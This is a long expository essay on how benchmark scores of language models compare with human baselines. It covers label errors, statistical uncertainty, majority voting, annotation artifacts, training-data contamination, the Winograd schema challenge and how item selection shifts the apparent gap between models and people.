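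Even a perfectly labelled test becomes less able to distinguish models as they improve. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes one error in twenty, the same proportion as going from 80% to 81%. Bowman and Dahl say that a few thousand items are enough to detect the improvement from 80%, but that detecting the one from 98% takes a hundred times as many. A simple calculation gives a factor of about 12, because high scores vary less from sample to sample. Either way, the invented test's 1,000 items are far too few to detect the improvement from 98%, since the standard error at that score is 0.44 points, more than four times the improvement.

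### The difference between 95% and 99.9%

An office that gives a model 200 short questions a day will get about ten wrong answers a day if the model is 95% accurate. Since nobody knows which ten are wrong, someone has to check all 200. At 99.9% accuracy, the office gets about one wrong answer a week and might reasonably check only the questions where a mistake would be serious. The gap in success rates widens when each answer feeds into the next. A 20-step job that any error would spoil succeeds 36% of the time at 95% accuracy per step and 98% of the time at 99.9%.

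Some jobs don't need the higher figure. In the comments on his post, Finnveden pointed out that people use spell checkers and translation programs even though they are less than 99% reliable. He thought an error rate of 0.1% to 1% would be fine for ordering cheap things. Someone who orders something every day might then receive the wrong item about once a year, compared with 18 times a year at a 5% error rate. Driving a car at high speed requires more than 99.99% reliability. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to check are worth automating only above 98%.

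Finnveden also suggested a way to convert benchmark scores to these figures. He thought many benchmarks select for difficult and ambiguous items, so he expected 90% on most of them to mean at least 99% in ordinary use. The researcher disagreed because he thought designers mainly choose tasks that are easy to run and on which models can make steady progress, and that the data are often easier than real work. The re-checked tests give some support to both views. The average model's score on SVAMP rose from 94% to 98.4% after the corrections, close to what Finnveden expected, while its score on Winograd stayed at 92%. These are still tidy test questions, so the results can't show how often the same models would fail on real questions in an office.

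Measuring reliability directly takes many tasks. Kwa estimates that finding the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. This estimate makes statistical sense because a model that fails one task in a hundred has only a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure, so completing them all is decent evidence that its failure rate is lower. With 150 tasks, as in the second-smallest of the platinum tests, the chance of no failures is 22%. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 tasks.

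The tasks have to be diverse because failures cluster in certain kinds of problems. Claude's rounding error occurred only in division problems, mostly when the answer had few divisors, so even 3,000 addition problems would not have revealed it.

Kwa adds that measuring a 99% horizon requires far less than 1% of the tasks to have wrong labels or other faults. If 2% are broken, even a perfect model scores at most 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon is zero. The invented test has a much larger share of faults. With its 60 wrong answer keys, a model with a true accuracy of 99% would be expected to score 93.1%, and one with 99.9% would score 93.9%. The difference is about one standard error, so the test could not distinguish the two models, even though the first fails ten times as often.

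Even after correcting for wrong keys with the formula above, the accuracy remains uncertain because the number of wrong keys is uncertain. If the true number were 50 or 70 instead of 60, the accuracy behind a score of 91% would be 95.7% or 97.8%. An uncertainty of one point in the audit therefore produces an uncertainty of about one point in the result. That is tolerable when comparing 91% with 89%, but too large to tell whether a model fails 1% or 0.1% of the time.

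A 99% time horizon read off METR's fitted curves mostly reflects the curve shape that the researchers assumed, because METR's formula has too few parameters to fit the top of the curve separately. LDJ, a forum commenter who has charted METR's horizons at 95% and 99% success, argues that reading values off smoothed curves instead of individual scores largely avoids label noise. But those curves are fitted to results from the same tasks, including their faults.

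His caution against treating 99% as the human level is better supported. On some tasks, people may succeed less than 90% or even 80% of the time. The researcher who commented on Finnveden's post had made a similar point about tests with low ceilings, where a model that matches people may only show that the people were unreliable. He thought people become reliable at work because they know the rules and what is at stake, and an annotator labelling isolated sentences knows little about either.

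## What the human score measures

Most human baselines come from people recruited by researchers, usually crowdworkers who take small paid jobs through a website. The researchers decide how much to train and pay them, how long to give them, what they may look up, how many items they answer and how to combine their answers into one score. Several of these choices can shift that score by more than the two points between the invented model's 91% and the human 89%.

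### Twenty examples and a vote

GLUE is a set of nine English tasks on single sentences or pairs, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. In May 2019 the best model averaged 83.9, and in *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) wanted to find out how much models could still improve. Earlier studies had tested people on some of the tasks using different methods, so Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers and used one method for all nine.

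For each task, workers read brief instructions and labelled 20 practice items, and they could click to see the correct labels. Those who got fewer than 65% right could not continue. The threshold was low because the researchers couldn't stop people from changing their answers after seeing the correct labels, so a stricter one would mostly have excluded honest workers. Five workers then labelled each test item, for about $17 an hour, and the majority label counted as the human answer. Each task had 500 test items, except one, which had 145.

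The human average on GLUE was 87.1, which isn't a percentage of items because the average mixes accuracy with other measures, such as correlation. Nangia and Bowman called it a conservative estimate, and their results support this. On the grammar task their workers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. On the task about duplicate questions, models beat the workers by more than 12 points on one of the two measures. But the models had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while the researchers had struggled to write short instructions that matched the labels, so the workers partly had to guess what counted as a duplicate.

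Restricting the test to items on which all five workers agreed raised the human average to 93.7. A model called BERT gained only three points, from 80.5 to 83.5. Workers can disagree on an item because it is hard or because the instructions don't cover it, but only difficulty should lower the score of a model trained on thousands of labels. Some of the largest human gains came on the tasks with the vaguest definitions, so imprecise instructions had probably lowered the human scores. In the reverse experiment, BERT was trained on at most 500 examples per task, and its average fell to 68.5.

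The human score stayed ahead of every model for about six weeks. By early July 2019 the best model scored 88.4, although it beat the human score on only four of the nine tasks, and Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) were already introducing a harder set of eight tasks in *SuperGLUE*. They took the human scores for four of these tasks from earlier papers and measured the other four themselves. Their workers did up to 30 practice items and had to score at or above the median of everyone who tried, so the baseline describes the better half of the applicants. The workers earned about $23.75 an hour. Five workers answered each of 100 items per task, or all 146 in the pronoun task, and the majority answer was again taken as the human answer.

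Wang and colleagues assembled the human average from several groups of people under several sets of rules. It came to 89.8, about 18 points above the best BERT-based system. By the time of *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Microsoft's DeBERTa led the ranking with 90.3, half a point above the human average.

### What a vote does to the score

Suppose five people answer a yes/no item, each is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens with probability

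10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.973.

The vote scores 97.3%, although none of the five is anywhere near that good.

People's errors tend to coincide, however, because the same items mislead many of them. If all five people always make the same mistakes, voting adds nothing and the score stays at 85%. For an intermediate case, suppose 100 of 1,000 items are traps that each person gets right only 30% of the time. Each person then needs about 91% on the other 900 to average 85% overall. The vote is right on 99% of the ordinary items but only 16% of the traps, because when each person is usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often. This gives the vote an overall score of 91%.

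Voting also brings human answers slightly closer to the most common reading, which Bowman and Dahl said models predict. In the earlier example, with 200 items that split readers 60 to 40, a vote of five careful readers would score 93.7%, compared with 92% for a single reader. The gain is small because the vote matches the more common reading of a 60–40 item only 68% of the time.

Published human baselines mix majority votes and individual scores, often without identifying which is which. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which has collected published human scores, lists the 95.6% on HellaSwag as a majority vote of five crowdworkers. If their errors were independent, five people who were each right about 82% of the time could have produced that score. GPT-3 scored 16 points below the vote, but it might then have been only about three points below a typical voter. On the analogies, where GPT-3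 scored higher than the human baseline, that baseline was the average score of college applicants.

SuperGLUE has the same inconsistency within its average human score. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the human score of 80% is the mean of individual annotators' scores, while most of the other tasks use majority votes. If five people each had an independent 80% chance of being right, their majority vote would be right 94% of the time. WiC's meanings are often debatable, so the real gain would be smaller, but voting would very likely have raised the human score.

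If the average person scores 89% on the invented test, a vote of five people would score almost 99% with independent errors, or about 94% with the 60 wrong keys supposed earlier. In both cases, the model's 91% is higher than the person's score but lower than the panel's. An employer who wants to replace one clerk should compare the model with one clerk, but a journal that has three referees read every paper should compare it with a panel.

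### How far luck can move the score

A percentage p measured on n items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side. If people answered only 100 of the invented items, as in SuperGLUE, their 89% is uncertain by about 6 points either way, and the model's 91% on all 1,000 by about 2. The difference between them could plausibly be anything from 4 points in the people's favour to 8 in the model's, so the two-point lead doesn't establish that the model is better.

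SuperGLUE contains an example of this. People scored 89.0% on 100 items of BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about a passage, and the best model in a later ranking scored 92.4% on all 3,245 items. The 3.4-point gap is barely more than one standard error of the human score. Changing the human BoolQ score by one standard error would also move the eight-task average by 0.4 points, which is most of DeBERTa's lead. Even the perfect scores are less certain than they look. People got 100 out of 100 on COPA, where the test-taker picks the likelier cause or effect of an event, but a panel that is right 97% of the time would get a perfect score about once in twenty tries.

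These intervals account only for the sampling of items. The people are also a sample, and adding items doesn't reduce the error from sampling people. If individuals' true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of five people has a standard error of 2.7 points even if each answers a million questions.

Having people and the model answer the same items helps, provided the researchers keep the answer to each item. Suppose each of 1,000 items has one human answer, and 110 of those answers are wrong, against 90 of the model's. If the errors fall on unrelated items, the two-point difference is uncertain by 2.6 points and could still be luck. If 70 items are answered wrongly by both, the results differ on only 60 items, with the model right on 40 and the human answer right on 20. The uncertainty then shrinks to 1.5 points, and the model's lead is probably real. The two averages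 are the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only the averages can't do this calculation.

### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

Failing to find a difference between human and model scores does not show that there is none. Suppose people's true score is 89% and the model's is 84%. If people were tested on 100 items and the model on 1,000, an ordinary significance test would miss this five-point gap about two times in three, and more often with a smaller human sample. If a non-significant result counted as parity, measuring people less precisely would therefore make parity easier to claim.

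An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of equality. Researchers state in advance the largest difference they would treat as unimportant, called the margin, and must then show that the true difference is smaller. They usually run two tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin. This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly within the margin.

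With a margin of three points, the invented comparison doesn't establish that the scores are equal, because the interval for the difference runs from −3.4 to +7.4. If people answered all 1,000 items and the errors were unrelated, the interval would run from −0.2 to +4.2. That still wouldn't establish equality, since the model could be more than three points better. It would establish score parity, which only requires that the model is no more than three points worse, because −0.2 is above −3. Statisticians call this one-sided comparison a non-inferiority test.

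Establishing equality within a smaller margin takes many more items. If people and models both score exactly 90% on separate sets of items, each set needs at least 540 items to establish equality within three points and about 4,900 to establish it within one. The right margin depends on the use, not on a statistical convention. In the office with 200 short questions a day, a three-point shortfall means six more wrong answers daily, which may or may not be tolerable.

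### Reviews of human baselines

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) looked at eight popular language benchmarks, on six of which systems outscored people. They then traced how researchers had obtained the human scores for SuperGLUE and for SQuAD, a reading test. SuperGLUE has ten parts, counting two diagnostic sets, and the best systems outscored people on six.

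On almost every part, people answered only a sample of the items (3% in BoolQ), so they and the systems took different tests. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, a test built from news articles, to the $23.75 that Wang and colleagues paid. Nobody reported the pay for MultiRC, another reading test. In the first version of SQuAD, workers were advised to answer five questions in two minutes. One worker's answer was then scored against the others', which probably underestimates people, since a sensible answer loses points whenever the others chose different words.

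Among the SuperGLUE tasks, humans trailed models by the most on MultiRC, at 7.8 points. The answer key for one MultiRC question marks "mass of the object" as true and "the object's mass" as false. A model may learn such quirks from the training items, but a careful person has no way to know them.

The evidence on pay is weaker. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low wages may explain some poor human scores, but nobody had tested this by paying two groups differently, and people also scored below the best systems on BoolQ, where the pay was highest. They found no real evidence that language models were superhuman, but said they could not claim the opposite without measurements under fair conditions. Their advice includes publishing each annotator's answers, which would allow the item-by-item comparison and a recount under any voting rule.

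Wei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 review of human baselines in model evaluations generally. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary, these baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between people and AI. Samples are often small, and researchers sometimes shorten the test for people to save money. The review includes a checklist and recommends calculating in advance how many participants a study needs.

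McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) draw on that review in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model has dangerous knowledge of chemistry or biology. A developer who cites a human baseline has to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how much time they had and which tools they could use. For full marks, the developer must also report how the participants were recruited and motivated, how long they spent on a typical question and how uncertain their score is. The standard covers only the reporting, so a poor baseline can pass if the developer describes it fully. Even in the example that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to illustrate good practice, the 15 experts' score of 62% has a wide interval, from 52% to 72%.

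*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Geminis, which shows progress but not how the model compares with a scientist. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

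They disclose a flaw specific to one of their six comparisons, a virology test on which the experts had to find every correct option while the model had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on an early version of the test that required picking one option and 44% on a later version that required finding them all. A change in format can therefore shift a score by more than many of the gaps between models and people.

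### Two measurements of the same human skill

Speech recognition researchers measured people's word error rate twice on the same recordings within half a year and got different results. Word error rate is the number of words a transcriber replaces, omits or adds, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. The recordings are telephone calls in a test set from the year 2000. In the Switchboard part, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in the CallHome part, friends and relatives chat.

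Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced the figure to a "personal communication" but could not establish its origin. Their employer, Microsoft, sent recordings every week to a commercial transcription firm, where one person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it. To measure the error rate of professionals doing their everyday job, the team added the test calls to one week's batch without comment. Their own system had a slightly lower error rate than the transcribers.

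Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, repeated the measurement for IBM. Their supplier chose three transcribers for the quality of their past work and familiarised them with the official transcription guidelines. Each listened to the audio three or four times, and a senior colleague then checked their transcripts. The table gives error rates as percentages.

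| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professionals | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3 to 6.1 | 6.9 to 8.7 |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1 to 5.6 | 6.8 to 7.8 |
| IBM's system | 5.5 | 10.3 |

Microsoft's lead on Switchboard was 0.1 points, or about 20 of roughly 21,000 words, which is well within chance. Saon and colleagues concluded that no system had reached human parity, but they had compared theirs with the best of the three transcribers. Its 5.5% error rate was lower than those of two transcribers before their transcripts were checked, and still lower than one's afterwards. On CallHome the choice of transcriber doesn't change the conclusion, because all three did much better than both systems.

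Microsoft's figure describes what a customer of a transcription service would have received in 2016, while IBM's describes what selected people can do when they take care. Much of the CallHome gap came from words that Microsoft's transcribers left out and IBM's best transcriber didn't, which may reflect instructions and patience more than hearing. As *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes, human transcribers also produced the reference. The speakers' exact words are known only from such transcripts, so all these error rates partly measure disagreement between people.

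### Which human?

Even a perfectly measured human baseline describes only one particular group. The scores below come from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection. A model that scored 80% on all four tests would be above every group in the middle column and below every group in the right column.

| Test | Below 80% | Above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Crowdworkers, 34.5% | Experts, 89.8% (the test authors' estimate) |
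| MATH (competition problems) | One computer science PhD student, 40% | One three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad, 90% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | Experts recruited by OpenAI, 69.7% | Experts in the original study, 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | Crowdworkers, 77% | A panel, 98% |

Some of these baselines are based on little data. Each MATH score comes from one person, and the expert score on MMLU was estimated rather than measured. Both groups on GPQA Diamond had or were working towards doctorates in the relevant science, yet their scores differ by more than 11 points, so calling a group "expert" doesn't determine how well it scores. The ARC-AGI-1 panel gets credit for a puzzle if at least two members solved some part of it, which is easier than getting most members to agree.

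Researchers still disagree about whom to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, with the same instructions, examples and tools as the AI system. This would suit a claim about people in general, but the baseline would be very low on specialised questions. The baseline in *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, came from 24 specialists who were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on their field beforehand. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Taking the better of two attempts alone raises the baseline by a little over half a standard deviation on average, if the results are independent and normally distributed.

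Many studies recruit whoever is available. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long tasks take people, recruited participants through the researchers' professional networks and recorded 733 attempts, 67.5% of them successful. It doesn't report the number of participants because its two sets of records can't be matched. This matters less for estimating task times, which the researchers did using the successful attempts, but it would make the 67.5% hard to use as a human score.

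The right human baseline for parity on short tasks is the people who do such tasks now. Finnveden's examples are people in customer service or routine assistant work. They have had weeks or years of practice, can look things up, and can ask a colleague what an odd request means. They are not experts in GPQA's sense, but they have had much more training than a crowdworker who has spent perhaps half an hour on 20 practice items.

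## Whether a high score reflects the ability being tested

When a person picks the right noun for a pronoun, few people doubt that they understood the sentence. A model may instead have used a clue in the wording or been trained on the item, and the hypothetical model's 91% score would then poorly predict how it handles new text.

### Answering without the question

To check whether the wording of test items gives away the answers, researchers can delete the part of each item that a test-taker should need. The model is then given only the hypothesis (the statement to be judged) in an entailment test, or only the options in a multiple-choice test. If the remaining wording doesn't give away the answers, the model should score no better than chance.

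A model can answer many entailment test items from the hypothesis alone, without seeing the text it should be compared with. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on only the hypotheses. It labelled about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI correctly, while always choosing the most common label would score only about a third. The crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses had fallen into habits, such as using "nobody" or "no" to contradict a text. A model trained on thousands of these items can learn those habits and gain an advantage over people, who, as Declerck and colleagues point out, cannot find such correlations.

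Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues ran the same kind of check on HellaSwag in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025). Each HellaSwag question has a short text and four possible endings. The right ending comes from a video caption or how-to article, and an early GPT model wrote the three wrong ones. The researchers gave models the endings without the text. The percentages below are derived from their breakdown of each model's answers, and random guessing would score 25%.

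| Model and scoring method | With the text | Without the text | With the text, on items missed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, names its choice | 92 | 70 | 83 |
| OLMo 2 32B, names its choice | 86 | 50 | 82 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, most probable ending | 84 | 62 | 63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, most probable ending | 62 | 47 | 36 |

The endings often contain clues to which one is right. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label all 10,042 items in the public validation set. On a sample, its labels agreed with those of human checkers about as well as the checkers agreed with each other. It found bad grammar or typos in the wrong endings of 69% of items and in the right endings of 24%. In 85% of items, it judged something in the wrong endings utterly implausible. One wrong ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. Right endings also tend to be longer, and Llama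 scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when it wasn't.

The study's main result is that about 68% of predictions stay the same when the text is missing or replaced with filler Latin. Some of that agreement is coincidence. A model that is right 92% of the time with the text and 70% without it would give the same answer to about 65% of items even if the two sets of answers were unrelated. Qwen, when it names its choice, gives the same answer to 70%. Llama gives the same answer to 69%, but coincidence would produce only about 36%. So Llama, the smaller model, seems to choose endings largely by how they look, while the evidence that Qwen does so is much weaker.

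A model that can answer without the text may still use the text when it has it, just as people who understand a story can also spot a garbled ending. The last column of the table is therefore more informative than the others, because it covers only the items that the model got wrong from the endings alone. Given the text as well, Qwen gets 83% of these items right when it names its choice. Llama's 36% is not far above chance. The published human score of 95.6% covers all the items, and nobody knows what people would score on each model's subset.

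The scoring method also matters. When researchers compare the probabilities a model assigns to the endings, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, a garbled ending is improbable whatever comes before it. The model can then gain points by recognising bad prose, which is close to what it was trained to do.

### Test items in the training text

Language models train on much of the public web, where many tests are posted with their answers. Suppose the invented model saw 200 of the 1,000 items in training and remembers every answer. It then needs to get only 710 of the other 800 right to score 910. That is 88.75%, just below the human 89%, so the memorized answers would account for its whole lead over humans.

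A parallel test can reveal whether benchmark items have leaked into a model's training data. Researchers write new items to the same specification, keep them private, and compare each model's scores on the two sets. The new items must be as hard as the old ones, because otherwise a lower score on them may only reflect their difficulty.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a new set of 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from a language model. The researchers matched the two sets on how often people solved the problems, how many steps a solution took and how large the answers were. The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems, and several model families scored lower at almost every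 size. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop further, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

GSM1k was large enough to reveal a drop of 8 points, but smaller leaks are harder to find. The invented model would be expected to score 88.75% on 1,000 new items, a drop of 2.25 points. The standard error of that difference is about 1.35 points, so an ordinary significance test would miss the leak more often than not, even though the leak changes who is ahead.

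Private items also become less useful as developers train newer models, and writing replacements is expensive. *MathArena* (2025), by Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, instead tests models on problems from annual mathematics competitions as soon as the problems come out. It found strong signs that models had been trained on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school competition. The best models still did well on hard 2025 competitions that they could not have been trained on.

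Good results on a parallel test rule out memorised answers but not shortcuts. If researchers built a new version of HellaSwag with the original method, its wrong endings would be just as clumsy, and a model that picks the least clumsy ending would score as well as before.

### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, with a kind of question he thought had no shortcuts. Turing-test contests were hard to judge, and programs that were plainly not intelligent had won them. Levesque modeled his questions on a pair of sentences from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators.

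The two sentences in each such pair, or schema, must differ by only a word or two, and the change must switch the noun that the pronoun refers to. People should resolve the pronoun without noticing that it is ambiguous. Word association must not be enough to resolve it, which rules out a sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any clue that doesn't involve the changed word points to the same noun in both sentences, so it gives the right answer only half the time.

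*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the history of the challenge. Davis wrote most of the schemas, at about three an hour, and the standard set has 273 sentences. The designers expected people to score close to 100%, but in one study people scored 92.1% on 143 schemas, and most measurements on similar sets of pronoun questions fall between 90% and 96%.

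In the only contest, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 pronoun problems. Language models then closed the gap with humans in about three years. The basic method is to replace the pronoun with each noun in turn and see which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. This method reached 63.7% on the standard set in 2018. By May 2019, a model with extra training on pronoun problems had reached 72.5%. That November, a model called RoBERTa scored 90.1% after training on WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 similar problems written by crowdworkers. GPT-3 scored 88.3% the following year without any such training.

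These scores are within a few points of the human one, but Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the models had not shown common sense. Two of them, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had set out the challenge with Levesque in a 2012 paper. They now wrote that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test commonsense reasoning. Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in a 2011 email to Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence. Another colleague had said that a smart graduate student could probably crack it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he achieved the 72.5% score.

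A high score may not reflect the ability being tested, partly because of the test items. An earlier study found that word association was enough to work out what the pronoun referred to in 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees. The schemas also cover a narrow range of knowledge. Only one involves what somebody knows about another person's beliefs, and hardly any involve crafts or farming.

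Another reason is that the designers mistakenly assumed a machine would have to do the task the way people seem to, by using knowledge of trophies and suitcases to work out which one is too large. Models that chose the right noun often failed to pick out the correct explanation for the choice. Kocijan and colleagues added that a model might use the fact that small things fit into large ones to resolve a pronoun, but not for anything else.

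Their evidence that common sense was still missing came largely from elsewhere, including nonsensical answers from language models and GPT-3's failure on an example from a 1972 thesis. All of it dates from 2022 or earlier, so it can't show what current models lack. Their argument about the inference is less dated. Models could score near the human level and still fail seriously on related tasks, which the people who had designed the test to prevent this hadn't expected. They also thought it likely that the same models would solve schemas about subjects missing from the collection. The skill would then cover pronoun resolution broadly but only a narrow part of common sense.

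### Changing one detail

Researchers can also use pairs like Winograd's to score a test more strictly. In a contrast set, they edit an item slightly so that its correct answer should change, then check whether the model's answer changes too. Suppose an item reads, "The bakery sells out by noon. Ines arrived at eleven. Could she still buy bread?" The answer is yes, but it changes to no if Ines arrived at one. A model that answers yes both times because bakeries sell bread earns half the points if each item counts separately, and none if it has to get both right.

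The researcher who commented on Finnveden's post recommended contrast sets for measuring human equivalence, because they test whether a model responds to the details that would change a person's mind. Finnveden called them a fair challenge. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Artzi and colleagues had experts edit items from ten datasets. Models of the time scored up to 25 points lower on the edited items.

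Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, applied the stricter scoring to Winograd's test. They retrained the RoBERTa model and had it answer both sentences of 136 pairs. It got 89.7% of the sentences right, but got both sentences right in only 79.4% of the pairs. On WinoGrande, its score fell from 71.5% to 58.5%.

The first two percentages correspond to 28 wrong sentences and 28 failed pairs, so the model got exactly one sentence wrong in each failed pair. Since the right noun differs between the two sentences, it must have chosen the same noun both times. In about a fifth of the pairs, then, changing the word that determines the right answer did not change the model's choice.

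People's scores would also fall under this scoring. If the invented model gets 91% on both the original items and the edited versions, it gets between 82% and 91% of the pairs, depending on how often both errors fall in the same pair. People with 89% on each would get between 78% and 89%. The model's two-point lead on single items could therefore become anything from a 13-point lead to a 7-point deficit. A fair comparison needs people's pair scores, which Elazar and colleagues don't report. But somebody who gets 92.1% of single sentences right must get at least 84% of pairs, which is still about five points more than RoBERTa. This comparison is rough because the two results come from different selections of schemas.

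Elazar and colleagues also tried deleting words, as in the HellaSwag check. Without its two nouns, the trophy example reads "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and RoBERTa still has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. It got 40% of such pairs right, against 25% for guessing. On WinoGrande it got 31%, so that test seems to contain fewer giveaways. RoBERTa solved the trophy pair with the nouns deleted, and the researchers suspect it had memorised the pair, which papers and articles have quoted hundreds of times.

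Their pair scores show how much an average can hide, but these models are small and old by current standards, so the scores don't indicate how often a 2026 model would overlook a changed word.

### Can a few examples rule out tricks?

Finnveden put little weight on fine-tuned models because models can exploit shortcuts. He put more weight on a single model that did well on almost all the tests with at most 100 examples of each. In the discussion under *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, he argued that a few-shot model has to use methods that carry over between tasks, and that these methods, whether called reasoning or statistics, would probably also work on new tasks of similar difficulty. He also found GPT-3 more impressive in use than its scores suggested, the opposite of what one would expect if it had merely learned tricks for the tests.

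The researcher agreed that a few-shot model's solutions should be more general, but he doubted that anyone could tell how general by looking at the tasks. People judge an item's difficulty by imagining how they would solve it, but a model may solve it differently. He also pointed out that a handful of examples can't fully specify a task. A person fills the gaps by working out what the questioner wants, while a language model predicts what text would come next. These methods often give the same answer, but he expected them to give different answers in unusual cases.

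His example was the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text from the 1980s that annotators had marked up with the grammatical structure of each sentence. Programs eventually made fewer errors on it than the annotators were thought to have made. But producing the right structure for a sentence did not teach the programs how changing the structure changes the meaning, which was why researchers wanted the structures.

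A model can pass a gameable test without being able to do the task being tested. The Winograd challenge turned out to be gameable in this sense. When Finnveden joked that "quite gameable" was another way of saying "quite easy", the researcher replied that the two are very different, since a model can really do an easy task.

Later evidence supports each of them on different points. The HellaSwag results favour the researcher. Chizhov and colleagues didn't fine-tune their models on the test, so the models had no labelled examples to learn its quirks from. The models could still exploit the clumsy endings, because language models learn to recognise improbable text in ordinary training. Limiting the number of examples prevents a model from learning tricks specific to one dataset, but it doesn't remove tricks the model has already learned.

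GPT-3's results on pronouns support Finnveden. Elazar and colleagues tested several older models without fine-tuning, and none beat chance on WinoGrande when they had to get both sentences of a pair right. They concluded that models learn most of this skill from the thousands of labelled items used in fine-tuning. GPT-3 had only the labelled items in its prompt and got 77.7% on WinoGrande, though it was scored one sentence at a time. Elazar and colleagues called its results on the original Winograd challenge "rather impressive", but noted that its training text had included some of the questions. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledged that the criticism of fine-tuned models doesn't apply to systems that learn without labels. Bowman and Dahl criticise most benchmarks but regard few-shot success as clear evidence of more general success. The leading models' steady scores on GSM1k also suggest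 that their skill was not confined to one set of items.

Finnveden's argument holds only if nobody has optimised the model for the tests, as he stated in the discussion. GPT-3 came close to meeting this condition, apart from the leaked questions. The condition is much harder to assume for current models, because once a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on large collections of questions and worked solutions. Even a developer who leaves out every test item may fit a model to the tests indirectly, because developers choose training data and design options partly by their effect on benchmark scores, as Chizhov and colleagues note.

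A model may therefore have trained on 40,000 similar examples even if its prompt contains none. Testers would still call its result zero-shot, because the term refers only to examples in the prompt. Finnveden's limit of 100 examples was supposed to restrict what a model could learn about a test, so for a current model the count has to include the examples it trained on. Outsiders can seldom find out how many there were.

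## How choosing and removing test items shifts the comparison

The choice of test items can make a model look much worse or much better relative to people than it would on everything the designers collected, even if the model was not trained on the test and does not exploit shortcuts. Designers seldom publish everything they collect. In adversarial filtering, they drop items that a chosen model gets right, to keep the test hard. In agreement filtering, they drop items on which human checkers fail or disagree, to keep the test fair. Designers also tend to retire a whole task once models reach the human score on it, and look for a harder one.

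| What designers remove | Model's score | Human score | People's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items a model gets right | Falls, usually most for that model | Holds or falls | Grows |
| Items people fail or dispute | Usually rises | Rises | Can grow or shrink |
| Whole tasks on which models match people | Falls on average | Changes little | Grows |

### How a five-point gap becomes sixty-five

Suppose researchers collect 10,000 items, of which people get 95% right and models A and B each get 90%. They want a harder test, so they publish only the 1,000 items that A got wrong. A now scores 0%. People still score 95% if their errors are independent of A's. B makes many of the same mistakes as A and gets only 30% of the published items right. The selection has widened the gap between people and B from 5 points to 65, although neither B nor the people have changed.

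The discarded items would give a very different impression, because B scored slightly higher than people on them. B made 700 of its 1,000 errors on the published items and only 300 on the other 9,000, which is a score of 96.7% on nine tenths of the pool.

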